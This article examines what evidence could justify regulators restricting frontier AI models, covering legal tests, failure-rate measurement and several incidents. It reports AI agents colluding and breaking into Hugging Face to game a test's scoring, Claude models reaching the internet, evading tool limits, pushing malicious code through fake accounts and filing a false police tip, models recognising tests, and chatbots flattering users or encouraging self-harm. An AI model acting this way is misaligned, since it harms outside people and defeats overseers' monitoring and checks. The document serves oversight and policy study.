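Even if the state proves foreseeability, to win the nuisance claim under California law it must also show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right, affecting a whole community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI can argue that the attack hurt one company and that wider harm is hypothetical. The state will probably answer that the practices that allowed the attack endanger many people, and Bonta's complaint alleges a risk to critical infrastructure.

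The deception claim may be easier to prove. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading promises about safety, and under the state's unfair competition law, the state generally needs to show only that such statements were likely to deceive the public. It could do this by comparing OpenAI's statements with its internal records, without showing that a catastrophe was likely. For either claim, the state has to convince the court only that its account is more likely true than not. But it filed the suit about four months after the attack, and a contested case could take years. Lawsuits are therefore better suited to changing how a company works than to stopping a model that might cause harm soon.

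### Proposals for a clearer test

Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block models, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein quotes his proposed test, which is that a model be found, "in light of third-party assessment, to present unacceptable risks". Under that test, officials in June would have needed an outside assessment of Amazon's report, which might have shown within days whether other models could do the same.

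In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that set a much stricter test. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

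Requiring a court's approval would have prevented an unexplained order like the one in June. The word "imminent" is more of a problem for rare failures. Suppose a model handles a billion conversations a week, and each has a one in 50 billion chance of giving someone the help they need to carry out a catastrophic attack. The chance of at least one such failure is about 2% in the next week but 65% in the next year. A judge could reasonably decide each week that the risk isn't imminent, until the failure happens. A test based on the risk over the time until a permanent fix is ready would avoid this problem, as would the reasoning in *Carburetors*, where the court accepted that NHTSA could act before anyone was hurt.

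The draft would also not cover harms short of a catastrophe. If a model gave fatal medical advice to one user in ten million, the government would need another law to restrict the model.

Amodei's later plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), relies less on evidence of failures. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. Labs would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Like the approval process for a new drug, the wait would apply even without any sign of danger. He opposes a general pause.

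According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. That's a fair worry about a plan from the head of a leading lab, since testing and delays could be harder for a new competitor to afford. But Sacks also defended the June order, which gave companies no published standard. A secret standard is at least as open to favouritism, because no outsider can check whether officials apply it equally. The risk of capture is a good reason to have someone other than the labs write the test, but it doesn't justify having no test.

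The Center for American Progress suggests a compromise in which Congress could let the president restrict a model temporarily, but require disclosure, allow companies to challenge the decision in court and perhaps let Congress overrule it. The group describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* adds that any trigger for review, such as the computing power used to train a model, should serve only as a first screen, followed by tests of dangerous capabilities and incident reports. That would separate the evidence needed to examine a model from the evidence needed to restrict it, which the June order did not do.

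### Actions and the evidence they require

| Law or proposal | Action | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Company reports a serious incident | Serious harm to which the model "directly or indirectly" led |
| EU AI Act | Scientific panel sends an alert | "Reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU |
| EU AI Act | AI Office evaluates a model | Documents that don't settle whether the company complies, or a systemic risk to investigate |
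| EU AI Act | Commission requests mitigation | "Serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation |
| EU AI Act | Commission requests restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| California's SB 53 | Company reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | One of four kinds of critical safety incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Company reports within 72 hours | Much the same incidents as in California |
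| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State stops a model | No such power |
| US export controls | Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access | "Unacceptable risk" of use by foreign military intelligence, or a technology essential to national security; no need to publish the evidence |
| California nuisance law | Court orders a company to change its practices | Probably a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right |
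| California unfair competition law | Court orders a company to stop deceptive practices | Statements likely to deceive the public |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Court lets the government block a model | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's June proposal | Government blocks deployment | "Unacceptable risks", in light of an outside assessment |
| Amodei's November plan | Government blocks training | Risky training |
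| Amodei's November plan | Lab waits 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next | A large gain in capability, with no evidence of harm |

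## How well can the failure rate of a frontier model be measured?

Officials who want to restrict a model will usually need some idea of how often it fails. They could estimate this from news stories, users' reports, tests before release or the company's logs. Only the logs record both what the model did in real use and how much people used it, and even an estimate from logs depends heavily on the search method.

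### Counting news stories

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, checked how well counts from news-based incident databases follow real events. They compared monthly totals since 2019 for 75 self-driving incidents in one such database, the AI Incident Database, with the collision reports that companies testing self-driving cars must file in California. The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.12 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.20.

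The paper also borrows an idea from public health, where officials often have to act on incomplete counts. It sorts each kind of incident into one of six phases:

1. no evidence that it has occurred
2. rare
3. expanding rapidly, with no effective controls
4. endemic (persistently common), with no effective controls
5. endemic, but with controls that reduce the harm
6. rare because controls work

Each phase has a suggested response, from monitoring to audits. But when Abraham and colleagues applied the same rules to the news stories and to California's reports, the phases matched in only 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Based on the news stories, 54% of months were in the first phase; based on California's reports, none were.

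They conclude that experts should choose the phase, using the counts as one input. To demonstrate this, they used the news stories to date Waymo's arrival in California, Cruise's expansion and Cruise's exit, which matched important changes in the official data. But they already knew this history, and the dates mark changes in the amount of driving, not in how dangerous the cars were.

Deepfakes are harder to measure because nobody records how often people make them. Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure for 296 deepfake incidents from the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight software tools. They found that the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, but bookmarks are a poor measure of attempted fraud. Classifying the risk also took some judgement. The six-phase rules put the recent period in phase five, but Abraham and colleagues chose phase four because nobody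 had shown that any control worked. Mengesha and colleagues, a group that includes three of the same people, decided that deepfake scams could not be classified because scammers don't report failed attempts. A regulator could use either paper to decide what to investigate, but neither gives a rate.

### Estimating use and harm separately

Mengesha and colleagues did produce a rate for chatbots and self-harm, by estimating use and harm separately for the United States:

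| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Of these, conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share that went wrong | 60% | 33% |

The total number of bad conversations rose by about two-thirds while the rate almost halved. A regulator needs the total to judge how urgent the problem is and the rate to judge whether safeguards are improving.

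Nearly everything in the table depends on figures from OpenAI. The company said about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to estimates of how many Americans use any chatbot. They multiplied the result by the share of "undesired" answers in OpenAI's own tests, which was roughly 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

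The fall in the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own product. OpenAI ran those tests on conversations it called "challenging", so 60% is probably too high for typical ones. The estimate also assumes that every other chatbot behaves like ChatGPT. Allowing for rough errors in their inputs, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59% weight to use having grown while the rate fell, 10% to both having grown, and 32% to the data being insufficient to tell.

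### Asking users

In their position paper on aggregated reporting, Dai and colleagues propose a system in which people report specific experiences with a particular AI system, somebody combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action, such as a return to an earlier version. They know of no public system like this in mainstream use for AI.

Patterns across individual reports are easy to neglect. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which must respond, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement that came from patterns across the complaints. The US vaccine reporting system, by contrast, exists to find such patterns in the reports it receives.

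For now, some failures come to light through social media. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, about a week after users began posting examples, some of which showed it encouraging people to stop taking their medication. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe delusions that seemed to come from long conversations with ChatGPT, but this prompted no comparable response. A rollback could not have fixed the delusions as easily, but Dai and colleagues also suspect that the flattery drew more attention because it affected everyone and made funny posts. Complaints on social media are therefore a biased sample even of the failures that users notice.

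Even a well-designed reporting system would not produce a failure rate by itself, for the same reasons that reports about drugs don't. A company that runs the system can look up the number of uses, but it can also ignore the results. An outside body can put pressure on the company but sees little beyond the reports.

A panel of volunteers could provide a failure rate if they shared all their conversations instead of only the bad ones. If 10,000 volunteers each shared ten conversations a week, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would turn up about once a week. A year would yield about 50 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 30%. But the panel would probably include few people who were in crisis or planning a crime, and some of the worst failures involve those users.

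### When almost every flag is false

The company already has the conversations, so it doesn't need volunteers. Because it can't read them all, it uses a classifier to flag suspected failures. The fast statistical tests described earlier depend on the company being able to recognise failures in its logs, which is difficult when failures are rare.

Suppose a model fails in one conversation in 100,000. The classifier catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, which sounds accurate. In ten million conversations, it would produce these results:

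| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real failures | 90 | 10 |
| 9,999,900 harmless conversations | About 10,000 | About 9,989,900 |

Fewer than one flag in 100 marks a real failure. Counting every flag as a failure would put the rate at one in 1,000, a hundred times too high. The number of flags is also a poor measure of trends, because doubling the true rate would raise it only from about 10,090 to 10,180, and chance alone typically changes a total of that size by about 100.

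The company could subtract the expected false flags, but only if it knew the classifier's error rate very precisely. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.101% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1%, that adds 100 false flags, which is more than the number of real ones. To measure the error rate that precisely, people would have to check nearly 40 million harmless conversations.

Having people read the flagged conversations is much easier. If they read a random 1,000 and find nine real failures, the full set probably contains between 40 and 170. A second classifier can also reduce the work if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both flag the same dark jokes, most of the false flags will remain.

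Reviewing flagged conversations can't reveal the ten failures that the classifier missed. These make up one in a million of the unflagged conversations, so by the rule of three, reviewers would have to read about three million of those and find no failures to rule out a rate that high. The company can plant known failures to see how many the classifier catches, but these may not resemble the failures that nobody has thought of. Reviewed logs therefore give a minimum failure rate, which is close to the true rate only for failures that the company knows how to describe.

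A failure rate also depends on whether failures are counted per response or per task. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's monitoring of its model Mythos Preview, which found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses). An agent may produce 200 responses in one task. At that length, a rate just under 0.01% would affect nearly one task in 50 if the incidents were spread evenly across tasks.

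### Four incidents and three very different rates

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which Claude had reached the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts. The company noticed the omission while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and in August it found a fourth incident in those transcripts, seven months after it happened.

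Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. If the search caught only half of such incidents, it would have had a 6% chance of finding all four. But Anthropic knew about those four when it designed the search, so the result is weaker evidence that the search would catch other kinds of incidents.

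Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, with the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations.

| Records searched | Runs or transcripts | Incidents | Apparent rate |
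|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber tests in which Claude might have reached the internet | 141,006 | 3 | One in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search | About 481 million | 4 | One in 120 million |
| AISI's hacking exercise | 43 | 9 | One in five |

None of these figures is Claude's failure rate. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity for this kind of failure, so including them makes the rate look very low. AISI's exercise gave the model an opportunity every time. All four of Anthropic's incidents came from one partner's tests, in which a faulty set-up connected Claude to the internet although it had been told it was in a simulation. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs with that fault. A regulator that receives a rate from a company should therefore first ask what the company used as the denominator.

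### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes four further kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

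In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to remember someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

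Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The notification actually came 81 days after the tip. Anthropic could have found the tip in its records at any time, but a search for violations of the model's instructions might have missed it, because those instructions forbade several actions but didn't rule out submitting forms. The police couldn't have reported the tip because a spam filter had hidden it from them.

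If a company tells a regulator that it knows of no failures this month, the regulator should ask how long the company usually takes to find failures. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

### Forecasting failures before release

By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one in 333. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from the same number of tests by estimating, for each query, the probability that the model gives the harmful answer, even if that is one in a million. They can calculate the probability of a particular sentence directly, without a million attempts, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word.

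The more queries somebody tries, the higher the probability for the most dangerous one will be. Jones and colleagues found that it usually rises in a predictable way. They turn each query's probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Among the most dangerous queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. If the line holds, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example it shrinks by a third:

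| Queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that the worst query works | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | One in a million | Test |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | One in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | One in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | One in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | One in 15 | Forecast |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failure.

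The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all query counts and models, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

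A regulator would probably care more about the share of queries that are dangerous. Estimates of that share were off by a factor of six or seven on average, even though no query in the test had crossed the danger threshold. That is too imprecise to compare two similar models, but it could distinguish a problem that affects one query in 10,000 from one that affects one in ten million.

Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, but a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many ways. A smaller experiment with whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku tested whether the method could predict if the worst query would work more than half the time, and its predictions were correct in 75% of cases.

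The forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers. The researchers checked forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million. They argue that this takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale, but the line is fitted to ten points, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

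Anthropic has since published case studies of agents altering records and hiding a code change, among other failures. It describes them as "concrete anchor points" that should help others measure similar behaviour. The cases show that such failures can happen, which helps in deciding what to count, but they don't show how often they happen.

### Why a model's failure rate keeps changing

Reports about a drug can accumulate for years because its tablets normally stay the same, but chatbots change too fast for that. In the self-harm estimate, the average failure rate for 2025 was 33%, but the version in use by December failed only 8% of OpenAI's tests. A regulator that acted on the yearly average would be relying on a figure that didn't describe the current version.

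Users' behavior also changes. Some people search for prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards and share the ones that work, whereas patients don't search for the dose that will hurt them. If 1% of conversations used a published jailbreak that succeeded half the time, those conversations alone would produce a failure rate of one in 200, regardless of what tests before release had found. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt in this way.

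Failures also come in clusters, as the four incidents in one partner's faulty tests did. If 100 users each encounter one failure in a month, the underlying monthly average is probably between 81 and 122. But if five users each encounter 20 failures in long conversations, there are only five independent events, and the average could be between about 32 and 233.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, which a car in a crash test can't do unless someone has programmed it to. Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on tests that tempted it to commit blackmail and other crimes. The model had often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). The same model later sent the false tip to a real police force.

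Recognising a test doesn't explain every difference. Anthropic edited one transcript from the four internet incidents to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

Improved test results are hard to interpret. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. Better training would probably have lowered the failure rate in real use too, but awareness of being tested may have left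 it unchanged.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

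The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. The reviewers' doubt matters because a reassuring result is good evidence only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a different one. Suppose Anthropic's methods would give a reassuring result 95% of the time if the risk were low and 80% of the time if it were high. A reassuring result would then be weak evidence, favouring low risk by only about 1.2 to 1.

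## Which evidence would justify which action against a frontier model?

Regulators of cars, devices and medicines often act without a precise failure rate, so the lack of one for frontier models need not prevent action. These regulators' legal tests don't cover general-purpose chatbots, but three recent cases give an idea of what each test would have allowed.

### Lawsuits over suicides

Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that sued OpenAI for his family that August. The suit alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). The mother of Sewell Setzer, who died at 14, was already suing Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. Plaintiffs had filed about two dozen suits over ChatGPT by July 2026, and their lawyers expected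 50 or more (Swift, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Fifty lawsuits are a good reason to investigate, but they can't show that ChatGPT raises the suicide rate. In late 2025 it had about 800 million weekly users. At roughly the world average rate of nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of those users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Chance alone typically moves a total of that size by about 270, and other influences can move it much further. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) notes that the American suicide rate rose 37% between 2000 and 2018, before these chatbots existed.

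*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society converted these shares into 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

Both shares count users in distress, regardless of how ChatGPT responded, so neither is a failure rate. The 0.15% share would have been the same whether ChatGPT had answered all 1.2 million users perfectly or disastrously. A safer chatbot could have a higher share, since people may confide more in software that helps them.

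To get a failure rate, a regulator would need to know how many of those users received a harmful answer. OpenAI said its updates had cut the rate of substandard answers about self-harm by about 65% in real use, but it didn't publish the starting rate. If 10% of the 1.2 million users had been getting such an answer each week, 42,000 a week would still get one. If the starting rate was 1%, the figure would be 4,200. OpenAI's standard is also hard to apply, since the clinicians who rated answers for the company agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

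Surveying users gives a far more alarming figure. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That figure depends on what they remembered and how they understood what the chatbot said. Because it covers chatbots in general, it would justify regulators demanding conversation records from several companies, but it isn't evidence against any particular model.

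### Does the chatbot add to the risk?

The latest clinical evidence is mostly about psychosis. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 patients at an American medical centre. In 28 cases, or 0.013%, they judged from the notes that chatbot use had worsened the patient's psychosis. The true number could be higher, because doctors who never asked about chatbots would have had nothing to record.

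Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients who had used chatbots for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes. People may be especially vulnerable early in the illness, but doctors probably also ask more questions during a first episode. Bergson and colleagues note that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. But the months after the release made up 57% of the period they searched, and chatbot use was growing quickly, so the timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o contributed. They also suggest that their figure of 0.013% agrees with OpenAI's figures, but theirs is a share of patients over more than three years, so it can't confirm OpenAI's shares of users and messages in one week.

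*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that a support group had collected from people reporting harm and from their families. The researchers found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 accounts and a death by suicide in four. ChatGPT featured in 68%, which may reflect its market share. The researchers call their results "preliminary signal detection", which seems right for unverified reports from people who chose to come forward.

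The clinicians who sorted these accounts always agreed on whether one described a death by suicide, but agreed much less on whether the chatbot had encouraged harm, which matters more for judging the software. A transcript would usually settle that question.

Testers can also look for the failure directly. In a test described by Psychiatric News, researchers gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 prompts with psychotic content and 79 neutral ones. In the free version, the psychotic prompts had 43 times the odds of getting a less appropriate answer than the neutral ones. In a newer paid version, they got less appropriate answers at nine times the rate. This is good evidence that the failure is repeatable, but not of how often it hurts anyone.

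To show that a chatbot adds risk, researchers have to compare people who use it with similar people who don't. Without that matching, the comparison would be misleading, because distress can lead people to use chatbots. Following the same person over time has a similar problem if a worsening illness leads to heavier use.

Random assignment avoids both problems. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to ChatGPT, a therapy chatbot or no chatbot. Their trial was far too small to detect rare harms. If a harm normally affects one person in 10,000 a year, a year-long trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

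A company can run a much larger comparison by randomly assigning users to two versions of its chatbot. With a million users on each version, about 1,500 in each group would show signs of suicidal planning in a week. If one version gave 5% of them a harmful answer and the other gave 10%, there would be about 75 bad cases against 150, far too large a difference to be chance. The comparison would show which version is more dangerous, but not whether either is worse than no chatbot. Regulators could require the company to report such results before a new version reaches everyone.

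### A break-in during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Agents that were meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents joined the exchange and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, studied mostly one week of activity, and relied heavily on AI to read the records.

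Dividing 700 by the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched wouldn't give a useful failure rate. The agents influenced one another, so statistically this was closer to one failure than to 700. The background rate of hacking hardly matters, since it's clear from the records which agents did what.

The records also contain evidence about causes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar kinds of cheating, which may have made the agents more likely to cheat.

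In late May, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach only on 20 July. It then isolated the model mainly responsible and delayed some training. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena in August, and California sued in November.

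It is less clear whether this was evidence about ChatGPT. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, and the test ran without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. When OpenAI later added ChatGPT's standard instructions and software to a test of this kind, it found that the tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold.

But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was releasing to customers that summer, also took part, and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators. A hundredfold reduction can also leave a serious problem. If agents attacked outside systems in one test run in 50, the reduced rate would be one in 5,000, and a million comparable tasks would still produce 200 attacks.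 Ordinary customers seldom set impossible hacking tasks, so the real number would probably be much lower, but nobody can calculate it from what OpenAI has published.

NHTSA could use ruptures in factory tests as evidence about the ARC inflators in cars because both came from the same production process. A failure in testing is similar evidence about a deployed AI model only if the tested version has the same weights and safeguards as the one customers get. Otherwise, the failure is a reason to repeat the test on the customers' version. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* offers a simple design for this. It put the same 30 questions to five chatbots through both the public website and the developers' interface.

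A regulator wouldn't need to settle the question before taking action over the tests themselves, because the tests had already harmed an outside company. An order to contain the agents better would be justified even if ChatGPT were perfectly safe.

### Users' anecdotes against good test results

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the standard tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version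 the next day.

The test results were much weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had no test for flattery before release, and people often like being flattered, so a version that flattered users would have done well in the trial.

Nobody knew how many conversations had gone wrong, but users' screenshots were better evidence because anyone could send a similar message to ChatGPT and see whether the problem happened again. Testers could estimate the background rate by giving the previous version the same messages and comparing the two versions' answers. Because OpenAI still had the previous version, it could easily correct the problem within days.

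The testers' unease before the release is harder to weigh as grounds for action. OpenAI now calls the release a mistake and has promised to block future releases based on such impressions, even when the numbers look good. But it hasn't said how often its testers felt uneasy about a version that turned out to be fine. A vague impression justified a few more days of testing, but a regulator could hardly have based an order on it.

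It is also easy to blame a harm on the wrong failure. Adam Raine died 13 days before the update's release, so the update can't have contributed to his death. If GPT-4o did contribute, the fault was in an earlier version, and undoing the update would not have fixed it.

### What each test would have allowed

| Case | Vehicle test | Device test | Medicine test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and self-harm | Investigate after one credible transcript; order a correction if the failure recurs in the current version | Require a report of each suspected death and order a study; no compulsory recall on the public evidence | Treat as a signal and consider a warning; no withdrawal yet |
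| Hugging Face break-in | Investigate at once; recall GPT-5.6 Sol only if the failure recurs with customers' safeguards | Require a report, because a recurrence could cause serious harm; order a study | Treat one well-documented case as a signal; too little evidence about the product to withdraw it |
| GPT-4o update | Investigate after the first repeatable examples; order a correction if the answers create an unreasonable risk of injury | Require a report if the answers could seriously harm someone; correct the software | Treat as a signal and pause the update while checking it |

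The vehicle test would be the easiest to meet in the self-harm cases, because NHTSA has to show a dangerous failure but not that the failure caused a particular death. Company logs showing that the current version repeatedly encouraged suicidal users would probably be enough. The transcripts in the lawsuits may not be enough, since many come from versions that OpenAI has replaced.

Withdrawing a chatbot under the medicine test would require weighing its harm against its benefit. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), a fifth of the adolescents and young adults surveyed had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. If chatbots help most of these users, withdrawal could lead to more deaths than it prevents. If chatbots mostly delay treatment, the case for a restriction is stronger than the lawsuits alone would make it. Nobody has good enough evidence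 to tell which is true, so a warning and a compulsory study are easier to defend than withdrawal.

### Must a government wait for a catastrophe?

All three cases allowed time to investigate and correct the fault, but some people fear AI failures that would kill thousands or be irreversible. They argue that governments must act on near misses because waiting for enough catastrophes to count would be too late. Abraham and colleagues write that decisions about AI "cannot wait for perfect data", and compare the problem to governing during the COVID-19 pandemic. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and held back its largest planned training run because of it.

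If companies have used advanced agents for three years without a catastrophe, then by the rule of three, that record rules out only rates above about one catastrophe a year. Ruling out a rate of one every 100 years by waiting would take 300 years without a catastrophe, and the models would have changed greatly long before then.

Sceptics reply that near misses don't give the rate either, because the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe is unknown. California alleges about 80 losses of control against OpenAI. If one such incident in 1,000 would become a catastrophe, together they carry about an 8% risk. If it is one in a million, the risk is below 0.01%. The FAA's forecast for the 737 MAX depended on a similar guess about pilots, but that guess drew on at least some flights and simulator sessions.

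A near miss can also have several explanations. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against confusing what the models did with what the surrounding system permitted. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts more weight on missed warnings and weak monitoring. Better procedures are the remedy if the staff were at fault, but they may only postpone the next attack if the models were.

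The best answer to this objection is to examine how close an incident came to disaster. At Hugging Face, several barriers failed, and the agents stole passwords and took control of servers. The harm stayed limited partly because the agents were pursuing a test score. If agents with the same abilities and a more destructive aim could have done far worse, the incident is alarming whoever was to blame. Some agents identified the attack as wrong and refused to join, which is mildly reassuring, but hundreds of others carried on. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in more depth, preferably by outsiders. That would make near misses less ambiguous, but it wouldn't produce a reliable probability of catastrophe.

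The objection about power is harder to answer. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, and METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. If one near miss were enough to shut down a company's models, a government could shut down whichever leading company it chose. The Center for American Progress raised a similar worry after the June order against Anthropic.

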